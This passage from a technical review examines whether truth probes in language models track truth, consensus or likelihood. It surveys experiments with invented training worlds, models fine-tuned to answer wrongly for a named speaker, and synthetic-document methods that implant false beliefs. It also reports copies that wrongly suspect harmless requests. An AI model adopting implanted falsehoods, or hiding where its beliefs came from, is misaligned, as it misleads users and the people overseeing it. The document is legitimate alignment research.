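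The choice of questions can leak the answer too. If a test written in 2025 includes a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been known until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of one published question set and 10% of another were easy for similar reasons. The remedy is to use only questions that would be settled by the test date whichever answer turned out to be correct.

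### Surprise, base rates and familiarity

Lists of later events usually come from the news, which reports surprising things. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) wrote false versions of newsworthy events, such as one in which Assad's government did not fall. The false versions tended to seem more plausible than the truth, and the untrained model often favoured them. The model also refused to answer open questions about these events half the time because the events happened after its cutoff, so Slocum and colleagues scored only the answers it gave.

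In a dataset of surprising events, the true statements are both unlikely and contrary to what people expected. A probe for likelihood and a probe for consensus would both score below chance, so their scores would not distinguish them. The dataset also needs surprising non-events, such as a widely expected rocket launch that the company cancelled. News reports are a poor source for these because journalists write less about events that did not happen. Forecasting sites are better because people write the questions in advance.

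A probe could predict the answers to many forecasting questions without assessing any particular case. If a dataset contained a statement for each of 100 cardinals saying that he would become pope, a probe that scored them all as false would be 99% accurate. A probe could also learn which kinds of event are common and which are rare, and base its predictions on that. Including the crowd's forecast in the regression removes much of this effect, because forecasters know the base rates too.

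A probe may detect whether the model has encountered a subject before. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another, replacing the names of famous people with invented ones so that the model could not rely on earlier training. Linear probes distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes had not been trained on. Names the model had never seen lay at one end of the same direction, and the most recently seen names lay at the other.

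A truth probe trained on older facts may partly learn to detect familiarity, because the model has probably read many of the true statements but few of the false ones. It would then give low scores to true statements about new people and events, as though the model represented them as false. Using the same names in the true and false versions of each statement prevents familiarity with the names from predicting T. To check for the problem directly, the researcher can write obviously true and obviously false statements about both old and new names, such as "[Name] was born before dying" and "[Name] died before being born". If the scores depend on how new the name is, the probe is partly detecting familiarity.

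## Invented worlds learned from scratch

Researchers can never be completely sure what a model trained on real text has read. They can remove that doubt by inventing a world. A computer program makes up a set of facts, writes documents about them and chooses which documents state them correctly. The researchers then train a small language model on only those documents, so its training data can't include information about later events or an encyclopedia's corrections of the errors.

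Suppose the program invents 1,000 towns, assigns each one a river, and writes ten documents about each town. In half of the towns, nine of the ten documents name the correct river, and in the other half, nine agree on a wrong one. The truth label T comes from the program's table of rivers. If consensus means what most documents assert, the consensus label C can be found by counting documents. The second half of the towns supplies as many popular falsehoods and unpopular truths as the researcher wants.

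This control makes the experiments less realistic. The worlds are simple and the models are small, so a result may not hold for models that learn from human writing.

### One correct solution and one wrong one

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses mathematics as its world. The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appears once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In another, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow one false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. Krestnikov trained models on each version and measured the probability they assigned to correct and wrong solutions.

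Comparing the correct solution with one wrong solution is a biased test. Suppose a problem has four possible errors, and a model has learned only that half of all solutions are correct. It gives the correct solution a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.125. The correct solution wins every comparison by four to one, although the model has only copied the frequencies in its training text.

Krestnikov therefore measures the correct solution's share of the probability:

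share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

The sum covers every error the program could have produced. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125) = 0.5. It is also 0.5 if the model remembers which error it saw and gives that error all the remaining probability. This value is the frequency-matching null, the share a model gets by copying frequencies. A higher share means the model favours correct solutions more than their frequency warrants.

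The same bias would affect a probe. In the example, a probe for likelihood would score the correct solution above all four errors, giving an AUROC of 1. A world with scattered errors therefore cannot separate truth from likelihood, even when half of its documents are wrong.

The table gives the results for four model sizes. The random errors had 12 possible forms per problem on average.

| Parameters | Random errors: pairwise accuracy | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
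|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Against random errors, the largest model's share was 9 points above the null, while it scored 37 points above chance on the pairwise test. At the same model size, the share was almost the same, 59.4%, on a second corpus from a different program.

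The smaller models' low shares do not mean that they favoured errors, because small models spread probability over strings they have never seen, which lowers the correct answer's share. On a related corpus with no wrong solutions, that share was 99.7% for the largest model but only 64.1% for the smallest. This leakage could hide a small preference for correct solutions.

No model favoured the correct solution over the one that followed the single false rule. The shares were slightly below 50%, mostly because the false solutions were a little shorter and models tend to give shorter strings more probability. On problems where both solutions had the same length, the shares were between 46.7% and 49.3%.

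In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov argued that models prefer truth because a correct theory compresses the training text better than several competing false ones. The main evidence was that pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. The share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, and Krestnikov withdrew the claim.

### Errors that a model can predict

A model can work out the wrong answer from the problem if the error follows a false rule, but not if it is a random slip. To test whether this matters, Krestnikov created wrong answers by adding an offset to a product. In one corpus the offset was random, and in the other, a digit in the problem determined which of ten offsets applied. Both corpora used the same list of possible errors.

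In a 474-million-parameter model, the share was 54.9% with random offsets and 43.4% with predictable ones. When the choice depended on two digits instead of one, which is harder to learn, the share was 49.2%. The reversal between random and predictable offsets also appeared in larger models with up to 3.08 billion parameters.

On average, the models still gave more probability to the correct answer than to the error that the table selected. When Krestnikov compared only these two answers, the correct one got 65.1% of the probability. Together, the two averages imply that the correct answer got about 43% of the total, the selected error about 23%, and all the other errors the remaining third. The saved results cannot show whether the models shifted towards the false system or only became less certain of their arithmetic.

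The models also failed to favor true statements over consistent errors in ordinary prose. Krestnikov mixed Wikipedia paragraphs with copies that had their names consistently replaced, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". On new paragraphs, the models gave the original version the higher probability in only 46 to 49% of pairs.

A consistent error doesn't always do as well as the truth. One consistent rule did worse when it changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

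### When errors outnumber correct solutions

If half of the solutions are correct, neither answer is the consensus. The conditions that matter most for consensus are those in which most solutions are wrong. With K random errors for each correct solution, copying frequencies gives a share of 1/(K + 1). The 86-million-parameter model stayed above this null:

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Null | Share |
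|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

With four errors per problem, each error got at most 16% on average, less than half as much as the correct solution. On solutions of equal length, the model exceeded the null by 7.3, 7.6 and 11.4 points, so its preference for correct solutions did not shrink as the number of errors per problem increased.

A shared false rule had the opposite effect. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one possible error.

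In the most extreme condition of each experiment, four-fifths of the solutions are wrong, but only the shared rule produces a consensus. Solutions that follow that rule have T = 0 and C = 1, and the model's output follows C. The comparison is inexact because the models differ in size. It also covers only outputs, since Krestnikov trained no probes, and a model that usually gives the majority's answer could still represent the minority's.

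### How a truth direction forms

Ravfogel and colleagues did examine activations. Their training sequences have the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". In a proportion ρ of the sequences, both attributes are correct. In the rest, both are random.

Suppose ρ is 0.5 and a model has memorised all the facts. If it ignores the first statement, it can give the correct second attribute a probability of only about 0.5. If it checks the first statement, it can be almost certain of the second attribute when the first is right, and spread its probability over all the attributes when the first is wrong. With many possible attributes, checking reduces the average prediction error on the second attribute by

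H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99.

Real text provides a weaker version of this incentive. Ravfogel and colleagues analysed 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. Two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as they would be if false events were scattered at random.

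The one-layer model checks the first statement by retrieving the attribute it has memorised for x and subtracting the attribute that appears in the text. If the two match, they cancel, leaving a shorter vector (list of activations) than if they differ. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true statement, this magnifies what remains, including the prediction of the second attribute, so the model becomes more confident. A linear probe can separate true statements from false ones after the normalisation but not before it.

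In a version with 512 subjects and a ρ of 0.99, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches. The linear truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences. It took longer when ρ was 0.999, and never appeared when every sequence was true. Small models with more standard architectures went through the same two phases, memorising facts and then developing a linear truth direction, on English sentences about real people and places.

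The pretrained model Llama 3 8B also responded to the truth of earlier statements. The probability it assigned to a correct attribute was about 4.6 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. Adding the truth direction to the activations tended to raise that probability again.

These sequences can't separate truth from consensus, because "true" in them means the attribute that usually accompanies the subject. False attributes are random, so none becomes common, and T and C agree on every fact. The mechanism detects departures from the usual answer, whether or not that answer is true. If 90% of the sequences about a subject had given it the same wrong attribute, the model would presumably have memorised that attribute, and the correct one would have failed the check.

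Adding a shared false rule to these sequences would test this directly. It would also take little compute, since Ravfogel and colleagues needed at most half an hour to train each of their synthetic models.

### Truthful and untruthful speakers

*Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment with speakers and invented arithmetic operators. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. If an operator truly means addition, a truthful speaker applies it to 3 and 2 and writes 5, while an untruthful speaker might subtract and write 1. Each line of the training text names the speaker and gives one equation.

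In one corpus, speakers A and B were truthful about nearly everything, and C and D about almost nothing. In another, each speaker was truthful about a different quarter of the operators. Joshi and colleagues trained linear probes on half of the operators to predict whether the model would answer truthfully, and tested them on the other half. The probes did better on the first corpus. Joshi and colleagues conclude that a model can tell true from false only if it can group truthful speakers together.

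The results could have other explanations. In the first corpus, C and D agree with each other as much as A and B do, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the corpus essentially unchanged. The probe may have learned which pair a speaker belongs to. In the second corpus, every operator has one truthful speaker and three untruthful ones, so the proportion of true equations falls from a half to a quarter. The probes could have done worse because true equations were now in the minority.

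They got a more encouraging result in a related corpus, where they trained one probe to recover the true answer to an equation and another to recover the false one. They tested both on equations that paired speakers with an operator those speakers had never used in the model's training data. The first probe recovered its target answer 92 to 100% of the time and the second 79 to 96%, whichever speaker the equation named. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation reached only 45 to 48% and 24 to 25%. A model can therefore represent two competing answers and use the speaker's name to choose between them.

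### What carries over to human error

A consistent false rule is a reasonable stand-in for a shared human error. For example, people who name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania may be following the rule that a state's largest city is its capital. Their error is predictable from the question, and many writers make it independently. Errors that follow no rule are more like typos, which no group of people believes.

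The resemblance is limited because the texts used by Krestnikov and by Ravfogel and colleagues have no speakers. They also contain no reports of what anyone thinks, such as "Most people believe the capital is Philadelphia." Training on them gives a model no reason to represent opinion separately from likely text. When the model's output follows the majority, frequency is enough to explain it, so the result is little evidence of whether a model that has a human simulator would use it.

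These worlds also contain little evidence that favours the truth, because a false rule explains its own solutions as well as the correct rule explains the others. One of Krestnikov's side experiments suggests that such evidence could help. When checks linking different kinds of problem were added, pairwise accuracy against consistent errors rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the 86-million-parameter one. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this experiment, so some of the rise may come from the bias of the pairwise test.

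The toy models are too simple to be used to predict where a truth direction will appear in a large model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* finds such directions in earlier layers for factual tasks and in later layers for reasoning tasks. A one-layer model that learns a single kind of fact cannot show this difference.

### A proposed corpus with speakers, evidence and opinions

No published study appears to combine speakers, evidence and reports of opinion in a corpus for training a model from scratch. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues came close in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), but they started from the pretrained model GPT-2. They invented a network of facts, gave simulated experts a mixture of correct and false beliefs about it, and fine-tuned the model on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions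 correctly. The experts' errors were independent, so the correct answer was usually still the most common one.

This proposed design uses an imaginary country with 4,000 wells. A well is safe if it is in chalk and unsafe if it is in granite, but the townspeople believe that clear water is safe and cloudy water is not. The wells are divided equally among the four combinations of rock and clarity, so whether a well is safe is independent of whether the townspeople believe it is. The labels below are for the statement that a well is safe, and C refers to the townspeople's belief.

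| | Clear water | Cloudy water |
|---|---|---|
| Chalk | T = 1, C = 1 (1,000 wells) | T = 1, C = 0 (1,000 wells) |
| Granite | T = 0, C = 1 (1,000 wells) | T = 0, C = 0 (1,000 wells) |

The corpus would contain records of each well's rock, clarity and number of illnesses, but no verdict on its safety. It would also contain verdicts by townspeople, who judge by clarity, and by surveyors, who judge by rock. It would include reports of opinion too, such as "Most townspeople think the Orrin well is safe". These reports would encourage the model to represent what people think even when the text is not expressing their view.

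Separate labels for each group follow the pattern of *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), which labels each statement about a short story twice, once by what is true in the story and once by what a character believes. In one story, a barista called Noor believes that a pitcher contains oat milk when it contains almond milk. "The pitcher contains almond milk" is therefore labeled true for the story and false for Noor.

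The researcher should vary how much each group writes, because otherwise the townspeople's opinion would also be the most frequent claim. If nine townspeople each write one wrong verdict on a well and one surveyor writes 20 correct ones, 90% of the speakers are wrong but 69% of the verdicts are right. Abreu and colleagues similarly had experts write more about subjects they knew. This let their models reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only a small part of the network.

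Each document could begin with a tag that names its source. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) gives some reason to expect a small model to use such tags. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, a special token at the start of the useful documents greatly increased how much the models learned from them. Tags may make the task unrealistically easy, though, since readers of real text often have to infer who is speaking. A second version of the corpus could replace the tags with differences in style. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) have already built a generator that writes contradictory documents about invented subjects in the styles of an encyclopedia, a newspaper, an internet forum and fan fiction.

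The main corpus should not mark any claim as true. To build safer systems, some researchers do want to mark claims as true. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* distinguishes "Newton has an apple" from a record that Newton said so, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes training data that separates the two kinds of statement. Training on such data directly encourages a model to represent truth separately from assertion. Such a model would be a useful comparison, because if a probe method fails even there, the method is probably at fault.

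The most informative test would use two versions of the country. In the second version, clear water is safe and rock makes no difference. The illness records change, but every verdict and every report of opinion stays the same, word for word. The researcher trains a model on each version, then trains a truth probe on the wells where truth and popular opinion agree, which have the same labels in both versions. On the remaining wells, the probe's scores should reverse between versions if it tracks truth, but not if it tracks either group's opinion. This design follows the Fodor's coin example by changing one temperature while the other stays fixed.

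A probe could pass this test by detecting illness, so the researcher should omit the illness records for the wells used in testing. The model then has to apply what it learned from other wells. The probe might also learn to recognise chalk or clear water. To prevent this, the researcher should add other subjects to the corpus, such as bridges and mushrooms, with their own true and false rules, and test the probe on subjects it wasn't trained on.

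The model must also be able to learn from the evidence. Before probing it, the researcher should check that it can predict illness at new wells and complete sentences about what townspeople think. Small models may fail because they are poor at combining facts from different documents. When Abreu and colleagues asked a billion-parameter model questions that required combining two experts' knowledge, it answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut. Letting it write out the intermediate step raised its accuracy to over 60%, but a model can't write out that step when it is probed on a bare statement.

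Each version of the country also needs several training runs. In Joshi and colleagues' corpus without consistently truthful speakers, the model gave the true answer a probability near 0 in some runs and near 1 in others, so the scores from a single pair of models could be reversed by chance. If small models cannot learn the evidence, a researcher can teach invented facts to a large pretrained model instead, but that model will already have learned a lot about what real people believe.

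## Invented facts taught to trained models

Researchers can further train a large pretrained model so that truth and assertion differ. Some have taught a model to give wrong answers on behalf of one named speaker. Others have trained it on thousands of documents that all treat the same false claim as true.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contains the name Bob. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 "quirky" models. In addition problems, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 23 + 14 = 47.

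Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice's name, using her answers as labels. On these prompts, a probe could succeed by detecting the correct answer or by detecting what the model is about to say. On prompts with Bob's name, the two differ. Mallen and colleagues measured how well each probe's scores matched the correct answers there, and expressed the result as a share of a gap:

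gap closed = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROCs against the correct answers. The floor, 0.53 on average, comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts. The ceiling, 0.89, comes from a probe trained to predict the correct answers on Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on the activations for both possible answers to a question, closed 89% of the gap, which implies an AUROC of about 0.85.

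In practice, people can label only the questions they can check. To imitate this, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. Arithmetic problems with larger numbers, for example, counted as harder. The best method still closed 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. CCS, which uses no labels, closed 54%. It closed only 15% when its training data also included Bob's questions, so being able to train on unlabelled questions did not help it.

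The choice of layer mattered too. On Bob's questions, probes on the middle layers usually still gave the correct answer, but probes on later layers sometimes gave Bob's wrong answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at its best layer. A researcher can apply this rule without knowing anything about Bob's errors.

These results show that a model can represent the correct answer while giving a different one, and that a probe can detect the correct answer without training on any of the errors. They don't show that the probe tracks truth rather than consensus, because nearly everyone agrees with Alice that 23 + 14 is 37. One hypothesis Mallen and colleagues considered is that a model represents either the truth or a typical persona's knowledge in every context, then adjusts its output to suit the character. A probe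 that detected the typical persona's knowledge would also have passed their tests.

One of the 12 question sets comes closer to a test of consensus. In it, Bob says that a city is the capital of its region if it is the largest city there, the same mistake that leads people to name Philadelphia as the capital of Pennsylvania. But the models barely learned this rule. The floor was 0.85 and the ceiling 0.88, so the gap was too small for the percentage to mean much.

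### Documents that presuppose a falsehood

Synthetic document fine-tuning changes what a model accepts as true in general, not just what it says when speaking as one character. Slocum and colleagues used it to implant 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, they began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. They then had a language model write textbook passages, news articles, academic papers and other documents set in that world, and trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, the model tended to bring up the implanted fact in unrelated conversations.

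They sorted the claims into four classes by how strongly they conflict with what the model has already learned:

| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law. |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. |
| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022. |
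| After the training cutoff | 5 | Assad's forces crushed the uprising of December 2024. |

The truth labels need checking, because one of the published summaries in the last class describes a real event, the attack on two Minnesota lawmakers on 14 June 2025.

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with two methods that take less compute. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts arguing for each claim and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes the weights of a single layer to link a subject to a new fact, such as cake baking to a temperature of 450°F.

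Direct editing mostly failed to change the model's answers consistently. Prompted models applied the claims in tasks such as writing code, but often abandoned them when told to question what they had learned or when another model argued against them. Models trained on documents usually defended the claims, except for some of the egregious ones. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

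### What probes detected

Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false answers about categories, such as whether an airline is a company or a plant. They applied it to multiple-choice questions about the implanted claims, with either the correct or the implanted answer filled in. They counted an implanted claim as a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false. Both prompting and document training had high success rates on most claims, but not on the most egregious ones.

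The probe therefore gave similar results for claims the model would keep asserting and claims it would soon drop. It may detect whatever the model is currently treating as true. Telling the models to scrutinise their beliefs lowered the probe's success rate more after prompting than after document training, which fits this explanation.

Sturgeon and colleagues got a different result with the same Llama model. When they asked it to play Darwin, their probe did not classify the errors of his era as true. Their prompts described a person who held certain beliefs, while Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the claims themselves. A truth-like feature could respond to an assertion without responding to a role. But the two teams also used different probes and question formats, so the comparison is only suggestive.

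The multiple-choice format creates its own confound. The probe reads the activations at the end of a single-letter answer. After training, the model would itself choose the letter for the implanted claim, so a probe that detected whether an answer matched the model's own choice would produce the same results. Slocum and colleagues also tried full-sentence answers, but the probe often scored the false versions as more likely to be true, even in the original model.

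They then ran a stricter test with what they call adversarial probes. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had not trained it. They trained each probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. They labeled the implanted falsehoods "false" in the probes' training data, so the probes could use any linear difference between them and true statements. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

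The probe may have relied on the style of the training documents, so its detections don't establish that the model still represents the claims as false. Slocum and colleagues broke the probe's direction down into interpretable features. Some concerned false claims, but others concerned hypothetical situations or things that are normal or unsurprising. The synthetic documents used words for surprise much more often than web text does, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe relied on this difference. Surprise is therefore a confound here, as it is in lists of recent news events. The probe caught more of the falsehoods about events before the cutoff when the implanted true facts were left out of its training data, which let it also use signs of synthetic text.

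The differences between the classes don't separate truth from consensus either. An inverse cube law of gravity is false, nearly everyone who knows the subject rejects it, and the untrained model gives it a low probability. Each of these is a reason to expect that it will be hard to implant. The probability that the untrained model gave to a claim accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of how well training implanted the claim.

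### Teaching a model to accept its prompt

Synthetic document fine-tuning requires a new training run for every fact or set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model that accepts any fact placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Each training document follows a tag containing the fact that the document treats as true. Some of the tagged facts are true, so that the tag does not signal falsehood.

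The models were tested on false facts that had not appeared in training. A response counted as a success if the model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. In one test, the trained model still asserted the false fact after two objections in 47% of conversations, a lower rate than for models trained on documents about a single fact but far higher than the original model's 0.6%.

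Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to estimate which words the model's activations would lead it to produce later. They counted how many of the ten strongest candidates were words such as "false" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after the model has read the tagged fact.

| Model | Tagged fact | Words for falsity in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
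| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one false fact | Other false facts | 0.324 |

After training, tagged falsehoods have almost the same count of words for falsity as tagged truths. This doesn't show that the model accepts them, because the training made such words less likely in general. For false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection placed in the prompt without a tag, the average count fell from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Among tagged facts, the count also did not predict which ones the model would defend (correlation 0.03). After an extra round of training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, the correlation was moderate and in the expected direction (−0.37).

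Unlike a truth probe, the lens looks for particular words. These include Chinese words for "myth" and "refute", which describe what people say about a claim as well as whether it is false. A low count could therefore mean that the model no longer predicts that anyone would object.

Sutradhar and Roger also found that training a model on false facts can make it more likely to treat other invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, as real. When asked whether such things were real or fictional, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. In models trained on documents about a single false fact, the average rose to 34%, although the documents were not about these things. In the model trained to accept tagged facts, it was 12%. If a probe scores an implanted claim as more true after training, part of the increase may therefore come from the model becoming more likely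 to accept unfamiliar claims in general. Researchers can measure this effect by including invented claims that the training documents never mention.

### The same probe on four models

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) did not train the probe on the implanted claims. They wrote four sets of documents about why people use AI assistants. Most users want to help others in one set, exploit others in another, pursue their own legitimate interests in a third, and simply finish a task in the fourth. The sets match in everything else, including tasks, settings and genres. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set, with 12,358 documents per copy.

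They trained a truth probe on the unmodified model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary along with their negations, and applied it unchanged to all four copies. In each copy, the probe scored the claims that copy had learned higher than those in the other three sets. The effect also held when they negated the claims.

This is a much cleaner comparison than testing one model on its own implanted facts. The sentences and the probe are the same for every copy, so neither the wording nor a probe trained on the quirks of synthetic documents can explain the result. The inputs are also plain statements, so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether an answer letter matches the model's preferred answer. Likelihood could still be a confound, since each copy was trained on thousands of documents supporting its own claims.

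The claims also affected the models' behavior. Copies trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies.

The documents tie the claims to expert opinion. Each set is based on a description that presents its claim as a finding accepted "across the literature". About 62% of the documents report the claim as a research result, and the rest treat it as common knowledge. A copy of the model that learns that most users exploit people therefore also learns that researchers agree on this. A probe for either proposition should give a higher score after training.

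### What a higher score means

Suppose an ordinary probe gives "Gravity follows an inverse cube law" a high score after the model is trained on that claim. The claim is still false and physicists still reject it, so T and C are both 0 and the score matches neither label. The probe is tracking what the model has accepted, meaning what it uses to answer questions and reason about related subjects.

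This does not count against the probe, since a direct translator should also report a falsehood that the system has accepted. In Friedl and colleagues' terms, such an answer is honest but not truthful.

The result does not rule out a human simulator either. The model has read 40,000 documents in which scientists, teachers and journalists all take the inverse cube law for granted. It may now predict that physicists accept the law, even though real physicists do not. Asking the model what most physicists believe about gravity, before and after training, would test this. If its answer changes, the higher score cannot distinguish truth from consensus.

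In two other experiments, Slocum and colleagues changed the documents used for training. Removing every named person and institution made no difference to how well training implanted the claims. Adding a notice to each document that its contents were false weakened the effect only for egregious claims. Agreement among the documents seems to matter more than whether they name a credible source. But documents without named sources still form a consensus if they all contain the same claim.

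### A proposed two-by-two

A better experiment, proposed here, would use documents that establish separately whether a claim is true and whether people believe it. A researcher invents 400 pairs of mountains, such as Mount Arvel and Mount Tessin. Surveyors' records give the height of each mountain but never compare the two. Reports of local polls give the share of residents who think each one is taller. The researcher tests the probe on the statement "Mount Arvel is taller than Mount Tessin". T is 1 if the statement is true according to the recorded heights, and C is 1 if most residents believe it. The table shows the scores that two ideal probes would give.

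| | Most residents say Arvel (C = 1) | Most residents say Tessin (C = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Arvel 2,310 m, Tessin 2,270 m (T = 1) | Truth probe: 1. Opinion probe: 1. | Truth probe: 1. Opinion probe: 0. |
| Arvel 2,270 m, Tessin 2,310 m (T = 0) | Truth probe: 0. Opinion probe: 1. | Truth probe: 0. Opinion probe: 0. |

As in the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the researcher trains four copies of a model and applies a probe trained on the unmodified original. Each pair of mountains moves to a different cell in each copy, so the same sentence appears once in all four cells. Comparing its scores across the copies shows the effects of truth and opinion with the wording held constant. The researcher also tests "Mount Tessin is taller than Mount Arvel", which reverses both labels without using "not". If a probe gives both versions high scores, it is probably detecting that the mountains are familiar.

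The documents should never contain the test sentences. A report that "most residents believe Mount Arvel is taller than Mount Tessin" would make the same words more likely in the test, and a probe that detects likelihood would then look like one that detects opinion. A poll result such as "71% of residents chose Arvel and 29% chose Tessin" would be safer. The researcher should still compute the likelihood of every test sentence under every copy of the model.

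Before interpreting the scores, the researcher needs to ask each copy which mountain is taller and which one most residents think is taller. These answers help to distinguish several outcomes:

- **The scores and the model's answers about height both follow the records.** If the model can also report the polls correctly, this favours the view that the probe tracks what the model accepts as true.
- **The scores follow the polls, but the answers about height follow the records.** This would be strong evidence that the probe tracks opinion, because the model has the correct answer available and the probe gives the popular one.
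- **The scores and the answers about height both follow the polls.** The model has probably accepted the popular view as fact, so the experiment can't separate the two readings.
- **The scores follow neither.** The model may have failed to connect the two heights. The researcher could add tables that list the heights side by side and repeat the experiment.

The third outcome is a serious risk. If a model can learn a claim from documents that carry a warning that it is false, it might also learn a claim from reports that many people believe it. Including more survey records or fewer polls would help the model learn the heights.

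Other people's beliefs are evidence, so a probe that tracks truth could still show a small effect of opinion. Suppose that the records alone make it 99% likely that Arvel is taller, and that the model expects residents to be right about such questions 70% of the time. A poll favouring Arvel would raise the probability to 99.6%, and a poll favouring Tessin would lower it to 97.7%. A model that weighed this evidence sensibly would therefore show an effect of about 2 percentage points. Probe scores are not always well-calibrated probabilities, so the researcher should compare the polls' effect on the probe with their effect on the probability that the model states for the same claim. If the polls move the probe score much more than the stated probability, the probe's direction probably includes opinion.

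The design would show whether an ordinary truth probe follows the reported opinions of local residents. It wouldn't rule out that the probe follows what a careful surveyor would conclude, since that conclusion always matches the recorded heights. No document compares the mountains, but anyone who read both records could compare them.

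## Results that no human knows

Burns suggested testing probes on questions that a strong model can answer and no person can. People have no shared belief about the answers, so a probe can't succeed by tracking consensus. This design is closest to the original problem of the diamond in the vault, where developers want the truth about scenes they can't judge themselves. It also goes further than the invented mountains, whose heights anyone could compare by reading the records. The difficulty is finding statements that nobody has judged but that a researcher can still label as true or false.

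### Burns's 50/50 criterion

Suppose, as Burns did, that a model has only two truth-like features, one for human opinion and one for its own belief. On a question far beyond human knowledge, people would say "I don't know", so the feature for human opinion should be near 50/50 between "true" and "false". The feature for the model's own belief should be close to one or the other. A researcher who had found both features could then tell which was which without knowing the answers.

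The CCS formula shows how this could work. A feature that gives 0.5 to both answers has a loss of

(0.5 − (1 − 0.5))² + min(0.5, 0.5)² = 0.25

while a confident, consistent belief has a loss of 0. Adding questions that no human can answer to CCS's training data would therefore favour the model's belief over its prediction of human opinion. But it would not favour that belief over other confident features, such as the word "Banana" at the end of a prompt. Truth labels help here, because a probe that tracks either bananas or human ignorance should have an AUROC of about 0.5.

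People who don't know the answer to a question may still think one answer is more likely. Someone asked whether a random odd 20-digit number is prime may know that only about 1 in 23 such numbers are. A good prediction of the probability that person would give to "prime" is about 0.04, which looks like a confident "false". Questions with two equally likely answers avoid this problem.

One reader of Burns's proposal objected that people are often confident and wrong, for example when someone has deceived them, and that a feature representing their opinion would then also indicate high confidence. Burns replied that the researcher can pick questions on which people have no opinion. This works for identifying the feature, but the researcher must then assume that the same direction still represents the model's belief when people are confidently mistaken, which is when it matters.

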